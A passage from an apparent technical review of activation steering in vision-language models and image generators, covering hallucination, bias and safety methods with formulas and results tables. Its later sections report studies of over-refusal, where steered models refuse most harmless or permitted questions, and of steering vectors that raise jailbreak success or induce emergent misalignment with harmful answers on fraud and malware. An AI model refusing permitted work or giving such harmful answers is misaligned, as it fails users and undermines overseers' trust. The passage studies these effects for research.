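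### What the extra supervision costs

KANSteer needs someone to name the intermediate stages and a model that can draw each of them. Butt and colleagues used 800 noise samples for training, which means 4,000 pictures per concept, and another 500 for validation. Ekin and Gandelsman compute their vector without any pictures. A language model takes about a minute to write the prompt pairs, and the search for strengths then generates about 14 pictures for each new prompt. Generating 4,000 pictures is practical with a one-step generator, and because the curve transfers to FLUX.1-dev, that slower model doesn't have to generate them.

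The more serious limitation is that the tests covered only the five named stages, and users can already get a named stage such as wavy hair by prompting for it. The curve is most useful for degrees that have no name, such as those between wavy and curly. One could fit the curve without the wavy stage and check whether it still passes through wavy hair.

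## Side effects of steering against hallucination

A vision-language model hallucinates when it describes something that isn't in the picture, such as a clock on a bare wall. Several groups have used steering to reduce hallucination. Their results are a good test of selectivity because a steered model can hallucinate less either by making better use of the picture or by saying less.

The most common benchmark, CHAIR, has the model describe photographs in which people have labelled the objects. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) defines its two scores as

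CHAIR_S = captions with a hallucinated object / all captions

CHAIR_I = hallucinated objects / all objects mentioned

and reports two checks beside them: recall, the share of the labelled objects that the caption mentions, and the length of the caption. POPE instead asks yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" AMBER includes both kinds of task and also tests attributes and relations. Its coverage score corresponds to recall.

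### VTI and Nullu

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models via Latent Space Steering*, started from the effect of noise on the vision encoder. When they added noise to a picture, most of the encoder's features hardly changed, but about 15% varied a lot. Averaging the features over many noisy copies reduced hallucination, whereas a single noisy copy increased it. But averaging loses detail and requires many runs of the encoder for every new picture. Their method, VTI (visual and textual intervention), therefore computes the effect of averaging once and adds it to new pictures as a vector:

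1. Take 50 pictures. For each one, hide random patches in 50 different ways, average the encoder's activations over these copies, and subtract the activations for the intact picture.
2. Find the leading principal component of these differences, separately for each layer and patch position. This is the visual direction.
3. Pair a correct caption of each picture with a version into which a GPT model has inserted hallucinations. Run the vision-language model on the picture with each caption, and subtract the last token's activation for the false caption from that for the correct one. The leading principal component of these differences is the textual direction.
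4. While the model answers new questions, add α times the visual direction at every layer of the vision encoder and β times the textual direction at every layer of the language model.

Only the textual direction comes from examples of hallucination. Liu and colleagues write that they hide a few patches of each picture to compute the visual direction, but they give the mask ratio as 0.99. If this means they hid 99% of each picture, the visual direction may partly represent the absence of a picture.

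On 500 photographs, VTI reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions that contained a hallucination from 51.0% to 35.8%, and recall rose slightly, from 75.2% to 76.8%. The visual direction alone reduced the share of captions with a hallucination to 43.2%, and the textual direction alone reduced it to 41.0%.

Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Nullu*, also compare true and false captions of the same picture, but they average the activations over all tokens and keep several principal components, four in the case of LLaVA-1.5. They then remove these components by editing the weights:

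W′ = (I − VVᵀ)W

where the columns of V are the components and W is a weight matrix in one of the later layers. This is the same kind of edit as building CASteer's formula into the weights, with several directions and β = 1, and it doesn't slow the model down.

Yang and colleagues interpreted the components by finding the words that each one promotes most. These were common words such as "background" and "middle", and they overlapped with the words LLaVA-1.5 uses most when its picture is distorted. The researchers concluded that the components represent what the language model tends to describe regardless of the picture. Removing the components may therefore also affect ordinary word choice.

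### Shorter captions and rarer words

In *Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested both methods again on 1,000 photographs, along with their own method, MESA. The table shows the results for LLaVA-1.5. The last column is a rough estimate of the share of captions that would contain a hallucination if steering had changed only their length.

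| Method | Captions with a hallucination | Hallucinated share of objects | Recall | Mean length | Expected from length alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 48.8% | 13.4% | 77.7% | 98.7 | – |
| VTI | 40.7% | 12.0% | 75.1% | 80.3 | 42.0% |
| Nullu | 44.8% | 13.0% | 75.1% | 97.8 | 48.5% |
| MESA | 31.0% | 8.6% | 75.8% | 93.5 | 47.0% |

The estimate assumes that hallucinations occur independently and at a constant rate per word. If a share p of captions with mean length L contains at least one, the expected share at length L′ is

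p′ = 1 − (1 − p)^(L′/L)

For VTI, this gives 1 − 0.512^(80.3/98.7) = 42.0%, so shorter captions could account for nearly all of the improvement.

To find out why VTI shortens captions, Zhang, Wang and colleagues looked at how the model stops. It ends an answer by choosing a special end-of-text token, which competes with all other tokens at every step. The margin

max_(y ≠ end) z_t(y) − z_t(end)

is the lead of the best other token at step t, where z_t is the logit. They fed the model the same text with and without VTI, so that differences in wording could not affect the comparison. VTI reduced the margin at every stage of the caption, which made stopping more likely. One possible reason is that the textual direction comes from the last token of a caption, exactly where the model has to choose between stopping and continuing.

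In Liu and colleagues' own test, VTI did much better. Mean caption length fell only from 102.2 to 93.8. By the same formula, that would reduce the share of captions with a hallucination from 51.0% to about 48.0%, but the actual share was 35.8%. They chose strengths for this test to keep the captions at a similar length, and they used beam search, which compares several continuations, whereas Zhang, Wang and colleagues always took the most likely next token. So VTI can reduce hallucination by more than the shorter captions would explain, depending on the settings.

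Nullu hardly changed the length of captions but changed which words the model used. In ordinary text, a word's frequency falls roughly as a power of its rank, a pattern called Zipf's law, so plotting the two on logarithmic scales gives a nearly straight line. Nullu made the line flatter because the model used common words less and rare words more. Zhang, Wang and colleagues regard this as a loss of control that could lead to new hallucinations. It could also mean that the descriptions became more specific, and we can't tell which is true from the frequencies alone.

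### MESA's attempt to separate the effects

Zhang, Wang and colleagues explain these side effects by splitting the steering direction into two parts:

d = h(V, X) − h(Ṽ, X) = Δ_hall + Δ_other

Here V is the picture, Ṽ is a degraded copy, and X is the text. Δ_hall is the change related to hallucination, and Δ_other is everything else that degrading the picture changes, including word choice and the model's tendency to stop. The equation doesn't determine the two parts, because any vector can be split into two in infinitely many ways, so MESA has to separate them through their effects on the model's predictions.

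Instead of degrading the picture at random, MESA trains a small network to alter the image tokens after the projector, with a limit on the size of the change. The training uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another:

D(P‖Q) = Σ_y P(y) log(P(y) / Q(y))

If P is the model's prediction with the altered tokens, the two losses are

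L_hall = Σ_k w_k D(P‖P_k)

L_preserve = D(P‖P_orig)

P_k is the prediction for the picture after the k-th kind of damage, such as blurring it, shuffling its pieces or leaving it out, and the weights w_k are larger for the kinds that change the prediction most. The first loss makes the model predict as it would for a damaged picture. The second keeps its prediction close to P_orig, the prediction for the intact picture, except on the five or so most likely tokens, where hallucinations usually appear. MESA then subtracts the activations produced with the altered tokens from the normal activations, takes the leading principal component of the differences at each layer, and adds it during generation.

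As the table shows, MESA reduced hallucination far more than the change in caption length would predict. On LLaVA-1.5, it also made captions about 5% shorter and lowered recall by 1.9 points. With random sampling of words, captions became 9–10% shorter and recall fell by one to four points. At a higher steering strength, recall dropped sharply. On Qwen-VL, MESA reduced the share of captions with a hallucination from 38.7% to 29.0% without shortening captions or reducing recall.

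It is less clear that MESA works for the reason given. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues used only the loss meant to preserve behaviour, 41.6% of captions contained a hallucination and the mean length was 93.8, almost as short as with both losses. With only the loss meant to capture hallucination, 46.4% of captions contained one, and captions became longer (104.4). So the preserving loss did more to reduce hallucination and didn't preserve caption length. One reason may be that the training targets come only from the first token of each answer, when the model would not normally stop.

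### Better grounding or fewer claims

The share of captions with a hallucination can fall substantially because captions mention fewer objects, even if the model uses the picture no better. Suppose each object a model mentions has an independent 10% chance of being absent from the picture. Then 47% of captions that mention six objects contain at least one hallucination (1 − 0.9⁶), compared with 34% of captions that mention four.

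The share of mentioned objects that are hallucinated stays at 10% in this example, but caption length can affect it too. If a model starts with the obvious objects and guesses towards the end, stopping early improves both scores. *Less is More* (2024) changed both hallucination and recall by cutting captions short or penalising length. *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning* (2026) found about ten times as much hallucination in InstructBLIP's long captions as in its short ones.

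*Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* (2026) reports that intervening on selected attention heads reduced hallucination but also shortened captions from 61.1 to 29.6 words and lowered recall from 78% to 70%. The paper acknowledges that a model can improve its score on CHAIR, a hallucination metric, by naming fewer objects.

Researchers have tried two corrections for length. *Mitigating Object Hallucination via Concentric Causal Attention* (2024) tests every method with limits of 64 and 512 tokens. This makes the tests more comparable, but a steered model can still stop well before the limit, as happened in the study of attention heads. *Dynamic Alignment Compensation for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) counts hallucinated objects per 100 tokens, which was 1.12 for LLaVA-1.5 without steering. This rate still falls if a model leaves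 out an unreliable ending or adds words that don't name objects. Comparing methods at equal length and equal recall would be a better test.

POPE avoids the problem of length but has a similar weakness, because a model can avoid false claims by answering "no" more often. In the version where the absent objects are common ones, such as chairs, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy rose from 83.2% to 86.4% with VTI and 87.6% with MESA. Half of the questions concern objects that are present, so one can work out both kinds of error from the precision and recall that Zhang, Wang and colleagues report:

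| Method | "Yes" for an absent object | "No" for a present object |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24% | 10% |
| VTI | 6% | 22% |
| MESA | 10% | 15% |

Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell present from absent objects from the general readiness to answer "yes". It measures the ability by

d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

where H is the share of "yes" answers for present objects, F the share for absent ones, and Φ the standard normal distribution function. The result is 2.0 without steering, 2.4 with VTI and 2.3 with MESA. So both methods did improve the model's use of the picture on this test. MESA is more accurate than VTI mainly because it makes the model less reluctant to answer "yes".

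### Tests on newer models

LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL both date from 2023, and newer models may hallucinate for different reasons. *Steer Where It Matters* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested its method, TLVS, on Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 2025 as well as on LLaVA-1.5. TLVS reduced the share of Qwen2.5-VL's captions with a hallucination from 24.0% to 12.0%, while recall fell from 86.7% to 83.9%. An existing method that fine-tunes the model on human corrections reduced the share to 13.4%, but recall fell to 62.7%.

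With TLVS, the share of mentioned objects that were hallucinated fell by only a quarter, from 7.0% to 5.2%. The steered captions may therefore have mentioned fewer objects, or the remaining errors may have been concentrated in fewer captions. Caption lengths would help distinguish these explanations, but the main results don't include them.

TLVS shows that steering strength matters as well as direction. On AMBER, applying the same strength to every word of Qwen2.5-VL's answers reduced coverage from 51.6% to 48.9%. Varying the strength according to how much the picture affects the next word raised coverage to 51.2% and reduced hallucination further.

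*Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) found smaller improvements on most newer models. The share of captions with a hallucination fell from 47.4% to 43.2% on Qwen2.5-VL and from 28.4% to 26.4% on InternVL3, both from 2025. The results for these models don't include recall or caption length. Unsteered Qwen2.5-VL's CHAIR score was about twice as high in this paper as in the test of TLVS, so CHAIR scores from different papers aren't comparable, even for the same model family.

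### Reducing bias and keeping accuracy

Efforts to reduce bias face a similar problem. In *DSO*, Monteiro Paes, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) showed vision-language models pictures of a man and a woman with the same occupation and asked, for example, "Who is the doctor?" An unbiased model should choose each equally often. For each occupation o, let Δ(o) be the share of answers that fit the gender stereotype minus the share that contradict it. The bias is the average of |Δ(o)| over all occupations. The absolute value prevents a preference for male doctors from cancelling a preference for male nurses.

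DSO (direct steering optimization) changes activations by

h′ = h + λ(a ⊙ h + b)

where ⊙ multiplies number by number. It learns a and b by reinforcement learning on 600 examples, and λ sets the strength afterwards. An answer earns −1 if it follows the model's more common choice for that occupation and +1 if it goes against it, which pushes the model towards an even split.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also prove a limit on the damage steering can do. If u is a measure of usefulness, such as accuracy, and D is the KL divergence of the steered model's answers from the original model's, then

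|E_steered[u] − E_original[u]| ≤ σ√(2D)

where σ describes how widely u varies. The proof uses a standard inequality to show that, for any s > 0, the difference is at most D/s + σ²s/2. This is smallest at s = √(2D)/σ, which gives the bound. For answers that are either right or wrong, σ is at most 1/2. A divergence of 0.02 can therefore change accuracy by at most 10 percentage points. At a divergence of 2 the limit is 100 points, so the bound guarantees nothing.

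In practice, the bound offers little protection. *DSO* didn't limit the divergence during training because, according to its supplement, bias kept falling even at values as high as 64. It also measured the divergence on the pictures of people at work, but the bound for another test requires the divergence on that test's own questions.

The table shows results before steering, with moderate steering and with full-strength steering. Accuracy is measured on pictures of two people with different occupations, where only one answer is right. MMMU measures general ability.

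| Model | Bias (%) | Accuracy (%) | MMMU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 32.7 / 22.9 / 15.9 | 95.7 / 95.1 / 94.0 | 41.3 / 39.9 / 36.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 25.8 / 15.4 / 8.7 | 96.5 / 95.7 / 80.0 | 46.0 / 44.9 / 37.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 26.9 / 23.5 / 10.7 | 92.4 / 90.5 / 82.8 | 40.2 / 41.0 / 39.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.5 / 19.3 / 15.0 | 95.4 / 95.9 / 95.4 | 46.7 / 48.1 / 47.3 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 30.2 / 24.6 / 23.4 | 94.8 / 94.2 / 88.0 | 37.0 / 40.0 / 36.6 |

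DSO reduced bias in every model, but at full strength the loss of accuracy ranged from zero in Gemma 3 12B to 16.5 points in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. MMMU scores were stable at moderate strength because Monteiro Paes and colleagues chose that strength to keep them within one standard error of their original values.

Difference in means increased bias in four of the five models, even at its best steering strength. A fixed vector pushes all choices in the same direction, so it can overcorrect some occupations while leaving others biased. In Gemma 3 12B, the method reduced the overall preference for stereotyped answers from 18.3% to 8.2% but raised the bias per occupation from 26.5% to 30.9%.

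A general benchmark can miss a severe drop in performance on the task itself. On a second set of pictures, full-strength DSO lowered Gemma 3 12B's accuracy at identifying occupations from 96.8% to 72.5%, while its MMMU score rose from 46.7% to 47.1%. A model that chose between the two people at random would have no bias but only 50% accuracy.

### Changes in safety behaviour in language models

The evidence here comes only from text models. Steering can change how a model responds to harmful requests even when the vector has a different purpose. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) computed vectors for various behaviours by difference in means, then tried to trick the steered models into giving harmful answers. Depending on the behaviour, the success rate of these attacks rose by up to 57% or fell by up to 50%.

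They attribute this to overlap with the directions that control refusal. If r is a refusal direction of length 1, adding a steering vector v at strength α changes the activation along r by α(v·r). If v also has length 1 and its cosine similarity with r is only −0.2, steering at a strength of 10 moves the activation 2 units away from refusal. So a vector that seems unrelated to safety can still affect it at high strength.

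Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, studied a more extreme case. Earlier work had shown that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on such code, ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same 6,000 programming requests, and used the average difference in activations to steer the original model. Without steering, the original model almost never gave harmful answers to two sets of harmful requests, but the steered model gave them in all 16 categories, including fraud and malware. Overall, it gave more coherent harmful answers than the fine-tuned model. Vectors from bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports also increased harmful answers.

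The effect grew with steering strength at first, then declined as the output became incoherent. A test using only high strengths could therefore miss the effect.

These vectors come from models researchers deliberately trained on bad examples, so a vector for an ordinary concept may not have the same effect. Both sets of requests mainly test whether a model refuses, so a weaker tendency to refuse could explain much of the result without any broader change in behaviour. Earlier findings also conflict. Cao and colleagues cite one 2025 study in which the effects of steering mostly stayed within one subject, and another in which vectors for insecure code also led to harmful answers on other subjects.

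It is still unknown whether vectors against hallucination affect safety in vision-language models. The tests of VTI, Nullu and MESA described above use ordinary photographs and harmless questions, so they can't detect a change in refusals.

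## Steering only when the input calls for it

A vector that makes a model refuse harmful requests can also make it refuse harmless ones. *Steering to Say No* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) steered a vision-language model to refuse questions outside a chosen school subject. Without protection for the permitted questions, the model refused 95% of questions outside the subject and 97% of those within it.

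Steering can also damage an image generator's output for ordinary prompts. Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) used linear optimal-transport maps to steer the generator Infinity away from unsafe pictures, whatever the prompt. A classifier no longer found any unsafe pictures, but the pictures for ordinary captions became close to noise, and their CLIP similarity to the captions fell from 0.33 to 0.07.

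Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, trace the problem in text models to the steering equation itself, because h′ = h + αv adds the same vector whether or not the request is harmful. A more general form is

h′ = h + s(h)

where the shift s(h) depends on the activation and should be close to zero for harmless inputs. Researchers have tried to achieve this with gates, with vectors computed for each input, with a projection that removes whatever harmless activations have in common, and with networks trained to leave harmless activations alone.

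### Gates

A gate multiplies the usual shift by the output of a detector:

s(h) = α g(h) v

In the simplest case, g(h) is 1 if the detector finds the unwanted concept and 0 otherwise. SHIFT uses a graded version, in which a classifier scales the steering strength for each picture.

One simple detector is a box. It opens the gate if every coordinate of the activation lies within the usual range for unsafe examples. But a box has corners where no unsafe example lies, and harmless activations may fall there. Chrabąszcz and colleagues therefore use the Mahalanobis distance, which takes the shape of the unsafe cluster into account:

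D²(h) = (h − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − m)

Here m is the mean of the unsafe activations and Σ is their covariance matrix. The gate opens if D² is below a threshold, for example the value that 95% of the unsafe examples fall below. Suppose two uncorrelated coordinates have variances of 4 and 0.25, and the threshold is 6. An activation 2 units from the mean along the first coordinate has D² = 4/4 = 1, so the gate opens. At the same distance along the second coordinate, D² = 4/0.25 = 16, so the gate stays closed. If there are more coordinates than examples, Σ has no inverse, so the researchers add a multiple of the identity matrix to Σ before inverting it.

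No gate can work if harmful and harmless inputs have almost the same activations. Park, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Misses Visual Risk*, found that this can happen when the danger is in the picture. They asked LLaVA-1.5-7B "How can I make the item in the image?" about pictures of weapons and of harmless objects such as chairs. The model gave little attention to the object, and the last token's activations for the two groups were hard to separate. Adding an instruction to refuse unsafe requests didn't make them easier to separate, but adding a one-sentence description of the picture did, and using both helped most.

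Their method, risk-adaptive steering, uses this finding to estimate the risk before the model answers:

1. The model describes the picture in one sentence. The method adds this description and a safety instruction to the question.
2. The model begins to answer the expanded question. The method compares its predictions for the first three tokens with its typical predictions when it refuses, which come from 50 harmful text requests. The result is a cosine similarity S, in which the three tokens have weights of 1, 0.3 and 0.09.
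3. A formula turns S into a risk score between 0 and 1, r = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(S − S_b))), where S_b is the average similarity in a small calibration set.
4. The model answers the original question. For the first three tokens, the method changes the last layer's activation to h′ = h + r(m_r − h), where m_r is the average activation at that position in a refusal.

For LLaVA-1.5-7B, S_b is 0.712 and a is about 16, so a similarity of 0.5 gives a risk of 0.03 and a similarity of 0.9 gives 0.95.

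The last formula is the same as h′ = (1 − r)h + r·m_r, so when r is 1, the average refusal activation completely replaces the original one. Because no later layer follows, the change affects only the choice of the next token. At high risk, the method in effect makes the model start its answer with words such as "I'm sorry".

Most of the protection comes from the expanded question. When the model answered that question without steering, 7.1% of harmful requests in one collection succeeded, compared with 7.6% for the full method and 47.2% for the original model. But the model's score on MM-Vet, a test of general ability, fell from 30.5 to 28.6, while the full method kept it at 30.5. Steering is useful here mainly because it lets the model answer harmless questions in their original form.

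### A vector for each input

Sometimes the right response isn't a refusal. If someone asks for medical or financial advice, a safe model might answer but suggest seeing an expert. Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Steer*, therefore compute a separate vector for each training input X. They add a desired completion T⁺ to the input in one run and an undesired one T⁻ in another, and subtract the last token's activations:

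z_X = h(X, T⁺) − h(X, T⁻)

A new input comes without the two completions needed to compute its steering vector z_X. A small network f therefore learns to predict z_X from h_X, the activation at the end of the question, by minimising the average of ‖z_X − f(h_X)‖². The shift αf(h_X) is then added to the model's activation at every token it generates.

They tested this on LLaVA-1.5 with pictures that contain the harmful part of a request.

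| Steering | Unsafe answers | Answers that recommend an expert | Quality (0 to 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 25.0% | 6.92 |
| Random vector | 18.3% | 22.4% | 6.36 |
| Average of all the vectors | 16.1% | 32.9% | 6.61 |
| Average refusal vector | 8.9% | 27.6% | 6.42 |
| Learning to Steer | 8.2% | 39.5% | 6.56 |

The second column covers only legal, financial and health questions. A fixed refusal vector prevented unsafe answers almost as well as Learning to Steer. Learning to Steer also makes the model recommend an expert more often, which the refusal vector hardly does. The random vector achieved almost half of the reduction in unsafe answers, so merely disturbing the model can make it look safer.

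Parekh and colleagues also used their method to reduce hallucination. It raised accuracy by 2 to 4 percentage points on the three versions of POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture, while steering with the average vector lowered accuracy slightly. They suggest that the vectors for different objects vary too much to average, but a simpler explanation may be that the vectors cancel. Each vector is the difference between the right and the wrong answer, and the right answer is "yes" for half of the questions and "no" for the other half. If the vectors mainly represent the difference between "yes" and "no", they point in opposite directions for the two halves and cancel when averaged.

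This also means that the network has to predict the right answer to predict the vector. Since it was trained on 70% of POPE, it may have partly learned to answer the benchmark's questions. When the model wrote free-form captions, the two hallucination scores fell by only about one point each, though recall rose and the captions stayed about the same length.

### Leaving harmless activations where they are

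Sheng and colleagues use linear algebra to make the shift vanish for harmless inputs. Their shift is

s(h) = λMPh

where P is a fixed projection and M a matrix fitted to the data. To find P, they put the activations for harmless prompts into the columns of a matrix H_b and look for directions x at right angles to all of them, so that xᵀH_b = 0. These directions form the null space. They are the eigenvectors of H_bH_bᵀ with an eigenvalue of zero, because

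xᵀH_bH_bᵀx = ‖H_bᵀx‖²

is zero only if x is at right angles to every column. If U contains these eigenvectors as columns, P = UUᵀ keeps the part of an activation that lies in the null space and removes the rest. Therefore Ph = 0 for every harmless activation in H_b, and also for any weighted sum of them, whatever M is.

M then has to turn what remains of a harmful activation into a refusal vector. If H_m contains the harmful activations and every column of R is the refusal vector, M minimises

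‖MPH_m − R‖² + a‖MP‖²

The second term keeps the matrix small. This is ordinary regularised regression, so the solution has an exact formula and needs no gradual training.

Suppose the harmless activations are (2, 0) and (3, 0). The null space is then the second axis, and P turns (x, y) into (0, y). A harmful activation (2, 1) becomes (0, 1), which M can turn into a refusal vector such as (−1, 3). With λ = 1, the harmful activation moves to (1, 4), while a new harmless activation (5, 0) doesn't move. But a harmless activation at (2, 0.1) moves by a tenth of the refusal vector, because the guarantee covers only activations that, like those in the sample, have no component in the null space.

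If the sample of harmless activations is large and varied, no direction is orthogonal to all of them. The method then has to keep directions with eigenvalues close to zero, so steering moves harmless activations slightly. A small sample gives an exact null space, but the guarantee then covers very few harmless activations.

*Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to models that read images and calls this version NullSteer. In its experiments, performance on ordinary tasks stopped improving after about eight harmless activations. Eight activations span at most eight of the 5,120 dimensions in LLaVA-1.5-13B's activations, so the theorem can't explain why other harmless inputs were largely unaffected. Scores on ordinary tests also rose or fell slightly, which wouldn't happen if the activations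 had stayed exactly the same.

NullSteer adds a third term to the regression, β‖MPH_m − V‖², where V contains the change in activation that the harmful parts of a picture cause. Minimising this term as printed makes the shift more like V, which encourages harmful directions, although Zhu and colleagues write that the term discourages them. The term improved the results slightly, so the formula may contain a sign error.

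### Training a network to do nothing

The fourth approach trains a network on both kinds of input, with a target for each. Yang and colleagues call their version configurable refusal, because the user chooses what the model should refuse. For questions outside the permitted subject, the target is the original activation plus a refusal vector. They compute this vector by running the model on each question with and without a fixed refusal, such as "Sorry," after it. This works even for models that wouldn't refuse on their own. For permitted questions, the target is the unchanged activation, and a gate learns to stay closed.

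A further term in the training loss is the squared cosine between the average shifts for the two groups,

(Δ_out · Δ_in)² / (‖Δ_out‖² ‖Δ_in‖²)

which is smallest when the shifts are at right angles. It turned out to be essential. Without it, LLaVA-1.5-7B refused 80.5–100% of permitted questions, depending on the subject, compared with 0–9.5% with it. If the other terms had worked as intended, the shift for permitted questions would have been close to zero and its direction wouldn't have mattered. So the gate and the instruction to change nothing were not enough by themselves.

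### Safety and over-refusal side by side

The table shows results before and after steering. For configurable refusal, "harmful" requests are those outside the permitted subject and "harmless" requests are those within it. The other figures for harmless requests come from XSTest, a set of requests that sound dangerous but aren't. For NullSteer, the XSTest figures are 100 minus the published score.

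| Method and model | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| NullSteer, LLaVA-1.5-13B | 53.6% → 10.3% | 2.0% → 1.2% |
| NullSteer, Qwen2-VL-7B | 76.4% → 13.3% | 26.4% → 25.5% |
| Risk-adaptive steering, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 48.3% → 6.7% | 4.0% → 7.2% |
| Configurable refusal, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 100% → 5.0% | 0.0% → 0.5% |
| Learning to Steer, LLaVA-1.5 | 27.6% → 8.2% | – |

The rows don't form a ranking, because the tests used different harmful requests. The NullSteer tests used pictures that an algorithm had altered to make the model comply. The figures for risk-adaptive steering are averages over five collections of attacks. Parekh and colleagues measured response quality instead of over-refusal, so their average could hide a rise in unnecessary refusals.

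Comparisons within one study are more informative. Park and colleagues also tested AutoSteer, an earlier method that steers only when an activation is close enough to an unsafe direction. It let 27.9% of harmful requests through and refused 62.4% of the harmless ones on XSTest. On OR-Bench, a harder set of harmless requests, it refused 89.3%, compared with 27.7% for risk-adaptive steering and 23.4% without steering. Steering only on selected inputs can therefore still cause over-refusal if the method selects far too many of them. Another earlier method, ASTRA, refused only 5.4% of the harmless requests on XSTest but let 29.0% of harmful requests through.

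ASTRA did better in the tests by Zhu and colleagues, which used the kind of altered pictures it was designed for. It let through 12.4% of attacks on LLaVA-1.5-13B and 15.5% on Qwen2-VL-7B, only about two percentage points more than NullSteer. Like NullSteer, it caused no additional refusals on XSTest. The null-space projection may therefore contribute less to NullSteer's low over-refusal than the theory implies.

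XSTest and OR-Bench come from research on language models and consist only of text, so they can't show whether a model refuses a harmless question because the picture contains a kitchen knife. Testing for that would be more relevant to a defence meant to detect danger in pictures.

Across four models and six choices of subject, configurable refusal made the models refuse 79.5–99.5% of questions outside the chosen subject and 0–10.5% of those within it. Fine-tuning on the same 400 examples was much less predictable, making LLaVA-1.5-7B refuse anywhere from 9% to 92% of questions outside the subject. These results may not carry over to safety, because telling a harmful chemistry question from a harmless one is harder than telling biology from other subjects.

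### Conditioned Activation Transport for image generators

Chrabąszcz and colleagues' Conditioned Activation Transport (CAT) combines a gate with a nonlinear map. They began with 2,300 pairs of prompts, 100 for each of 23 kinds of unsafe content. A language model wrote the pairs, and the two prompts in each pair had to be similar in meaning. One pair contrasts growing lettuce in a kitchen with growing marijuana in a hidden room.

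CAT averages the activations over all tokens to get z̄, and adds the same shift to every token:

h′ = h + α g(z̄)(T(z̄) − z̄)

The map T(z) = z + N(z) contains a small neural network N that starts out as zero, so the untrained map changes nothing. Training minimises

‖z_s − T(z_u)‖ + λ‖z_s − T(z_s)‖

where z_u and z_s are the averaged activations for the unsafe and safe prompts in a pair. The first term moves unsafe activations to their safe partners. The second, which the researchers call regularisation, penalises any change to activations that are already safe.

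They argue that the map has to be nonlinear, and illustrate this with four artificial datasets in two dimensions:

- When the two groups are round clouds in different places, a plain mean shift, a linear transport map and CAT's network all work.
- When one group is a horizontal oval and the other a vertical oval with the same centre, the mean shift is close to zero and does nothing. The linear map squeezed the points into a thin strip, and only the network matched the target.
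- When the unsafe group is a crescent and the safe group a round cloud, the linear map shrinks the crescent but can't straighten it. The network can.
- When four clusters have to move in conflicting directions, one average shift suits none of them, while the network moves each cluster separately.

The second example doesn't support the argument. If the oval has standard deviations of 3 and 1, a linear map can change them to exactly 1 and 3 by dividing the first coordinate by 3 and multiplying the second by 3. This requires no rotation, although Chrabąszcz and colleagues write that the linear map fails because it can't rotate the oval. The last two examples are sound, but they don't show that real activations have such shapes.

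The main experiments used Z-Image, a single-stream diffusion transformer, and Infinity, which generates a picture token by token instead of by removing noise. The researchers steered the second half of the layers in both the text encoder and the image network. They tested on 10% of the pairs, or 230. The table gives the share of pictures that a classifier flagged for unsafe prompts, and the CLIP similarity for ordinary captions. Each row shows the best combination of gate and strength.

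| Method | Z-Image: unsafe | Z-Image: CLIP | Infinity: unsafe | Infinity: CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 33.9% | 0.35 | 31.7% | 0.33 |
| Difference in means | 9.6% | 0.34 | 12.2% | 0.32 |
| Linear transport | 2.6% | 0.22 | 2.6% | 0.16 |
| CAT | 7.0% | 0.33 | 4.8% | 0.32 |

CAT has a clear advantage on Infinity. On Z-Image, it beats difference in means by only six pictures out of 230, and its CLIP similarity is slightly lower. One fixed vector per layer, with a box gate, therefore worked nearly as well as CAT on that model.

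The distance gate contributed little to these results. The best version of CAT used no gate on Z-Image and the older box gate on Infinity. On Z-Image, every method combined with the distance gate left 34.8% of pictures unsafe, about the same as no steering. The gate apparently stayed closed even for unsafe prompts, possibly because the activations have more coordinates than there are training examples, so new unsafe activations can lie further from the mean than the examples that set the threshold.

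The penalty for changing safe activations was more useful, but not always sufficient. It made a gate unnecessary on Z-Image. On Infinity, CLIP similarity was only 0.18 with the penalty alone, and adding the box gate raised it to 0.32.

The best place to steer also differed between the two models. On Infinity, steering only the text encoder left 30.4% of pictures unsafe and steering only the image network left 33.0%, so steering both was necessary. On Z-Image, steering the text encoder alone worked better than steering both. It left 2.2% of pictures unsafe, with a CLIP similarity of 0.32.

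Ordinary captions are an easy test of whether steering spoils harmless pictures. The safe prompts in the 230 test pairs would be a harder test, because they are close to the unsafe prompts and a gate is most likely to confuse the two. CAT averages over all tokens, so it may miss an unsafe detail in a small part of a picture. More generally, inputs designed to get around a defence can make it less effective, and a model may retain concepts that a method seems to have erased.

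### Refusing when the picture doesn't contain the answer

A model should also decline to answer when the picture doesn't contain the information needed, such as when someone asks about an object that isn't there. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (Suresh, Dayal and colleagues, 2026) compared instructions, further training and steering as ways to encourage this. The study used 900 unanswerable but harmless questions about 176 pictures.

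Their steering vector is the average activation for questions the model refused minus the average for questions it answered. All the questions were unanswerable, so the vector represents whether the model refuses rather than whether a question is answerable. They matched the two groups by question type and used separate data to choose one layer and one strength for each model. They then applied the same vector to every input, without a gate.

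| Share of unanswerable questions refused | InternVL3-2B | InternVL3-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
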